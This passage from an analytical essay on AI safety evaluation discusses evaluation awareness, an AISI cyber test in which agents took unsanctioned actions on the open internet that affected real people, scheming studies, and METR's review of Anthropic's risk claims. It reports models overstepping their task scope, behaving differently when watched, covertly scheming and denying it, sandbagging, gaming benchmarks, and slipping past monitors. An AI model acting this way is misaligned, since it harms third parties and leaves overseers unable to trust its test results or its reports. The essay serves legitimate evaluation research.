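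The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble use. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise count towards the bound, which becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-w)}.$$

Anthropic found that awareness had affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts. If $w$ is 43%, the bound from 3,000 clean runs rises only to 0.18%. But if the model recognised 99% of the runs, the other 1% would be 30 runs, and the bound would be about 10%. If it recognised them all, there would be no bound.

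A tester therefore needs a good estimate of $w$, especially when $w$ is high. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring awareness imperfect and thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### What one bad episode shows

A single episode of bad behaviour, like a single success on a cyber range, proves that the behaviour can occur under those conditions, but it doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere or what causes it.

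In July 2026, AISI found that models in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, two models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, including some directed at real people. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions. Claude Mythos 5 took the others.

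Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. They were not entirely independent, because agents sometimes left public notes that others could use. One early action could have made later ones more likely, so the interval should be wider.

The 8.2% also comes from an unusual situation. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, and it tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, which is not how the public gets them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly treats published cases of models exploiting their tests as examples under particular tasks and tools, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

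The cause is harder to establish than the rate. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do with the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier ones partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

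These explanations lead to different predictions. If unclear instructions mainly caused the behaviour, adding a clarifying sentence to the prompt should almost eliminate it. If the model will do harm to finish a task, the sentence should reduce the behaviour less, and similar behaviour should appear in tasks unrelated to hacking. A tester could repeat the exercise many times in a sealed simulation, with and without the sentence, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

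AISI has published two follow-ups, according to the summaries on its blog. In the first, a set of simulations published in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out one type of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. The second, published in October, was an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack. Simulations let researchers compare models, which was not possible with the original incident because nobody had designed it as an experiment. However, simulations bring back the problem of awareness, since a model may behave differently if it notices that the internet around it is artificial.

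### Lessons from research on apes

Well before this incident, researchers had argued about how to interpret such episodes. Many studies since 2024 have reported examples of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, compared these studies with 1970s attempts to teach apes language.

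In the best-known anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or may have signed once for the water and once for the bird. Researchers couldn't tell which from one striking example. They would have needed a record of all the combinations Washoe signed, including the meaningless ones. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to the teachers' prompts.

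Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Some of the evidence is anecdotal, and researchers may pick the most alarming of many transcripts. Some studies lack a control condition, so they can't show that a model's behaviour depends on the goal it supposedly has. The descriptions can also be loaded. Writing that a model "schemed" or "pretended" assumes a theory about why it acted. Researchers can avoid this by reporting only that the model changed a file and then denied doing so.

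Researchers can easily slip into loaded language, even in careful work. peralice originally described Fable 5.2 as "very, very paranoid" in the post's title, but changed the title after a comment from another researcher, Tim Hua, and said the description might not be true.

The usual reply is that a demonstration is meant only to show that something is possible. One case is enough for that, and a researcher who waited for reliable rates might publish the warning too late. This is a good reply to the complaint about anecdotes, as long as the headline is limited to that claim, but it works less well against the other complaints. Showing that a model can scheme still requires an actual case of scheming, and without a control, the same transcript could come from a confused model or one following a suggestion in its instructions.

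Some newer studies have better controls. *AutoHoney* gave models goals that conflicted with their task and varied the goal, the threat to it, the scope of the task and its urgency. Whether the model had a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. Urgency had little effect. The experiment shows which conditions bring out scheming in models that researchers have nudged towards it. It can't show how often a model would scheme without the nudge, which is what most people want to know.

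### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Developers still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would have trouble doing serious harm unnoticed. Two others are that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has discovered is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it existed.

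In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

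These two conclusions are compatible because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and able to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance that it would succeed in causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk is 6%. Reassurance based on a model's limits therefore has to be checked again after every substantial gain in ability.

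Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, the claim of low risk had not passed a severe test, because the evidence might have been much the same if the claim were false. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

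The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run new tests or inspect the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change any of its conclusions. The review is a useful outside check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't fix weaknesses in the tests that both organisations relied on.

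Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suspects that the alignment benchmark scores companies report are also hard to interpret, because training may have made the models better behaved or may only have taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Training that only teaches the benchmarks could inflate many scores at once, as with capability benchmarks.

### What stronger evidence would look like

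Tests would be better if they measured the effect of evaluation awareness as well as how common it is. A tester can run the same task with and without the features that make it look like a test, then report the rate of bad actions in each condition. If the rates are close, the existing scores become much more believable. Ulurmak and Kurban want claims about awareness to state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Without these, nobody can compare one model's 43% with another's.

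Developers can also check whether their methods would catch a misaligned model. One team trains several models, some with a hidden fault, and a second team tries to identify the faulty ones. AISI has used such an "auditing game" to compare ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. The game measures the probability that an audit would find a fault if there were one, which an audit that finds nothing doesn't provide by itself.

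Suppose auditors catch 90% of the models with planted faults and never flag a sound one. If they did as well on faults that arise by accident in training, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for misalignment and would lower a 5% probability to about 0.5%. But planted faults may be easier to find. If auditors caught only half of the accidental ones, a clean audit would lower the probability only to 2.6%. It would make sense to plant faults of many kinds and pay most attention to the kinds that auditors miss.

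Evidence from real use avoids some of the artificiality. OpenAI's estimate of 1 in 400 came from a deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to requests that people had sent for other purposes. The simulation contains no honeypot for the model to notice, and its sample resembles the work people gave earlier models. It will still miss very rare situations and those that arise only once a more capable model has new tools or responsibilities.

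OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that actively search for bad behaviour. Triangulation needs this kind of variety because a model that recognises a honeypot may still behave as usual in ordinary work. But according to a METR summary, two researchers who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks found several new vulnerabilities. If monitors miss the same well-hidden actions that graders miss in tests, the two sources are less independent than they appear.

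When something goes wrong, outsiders need enough access to work out why. In July 2026, METR set out the questions an external investigation of such behaviour should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings. Anthropic has since planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. Preparing for outside scrutiny has already helped, because Anthropic found the transcripts its first scan had missed, and with them the fourth incident, while gathering material to send to METR.
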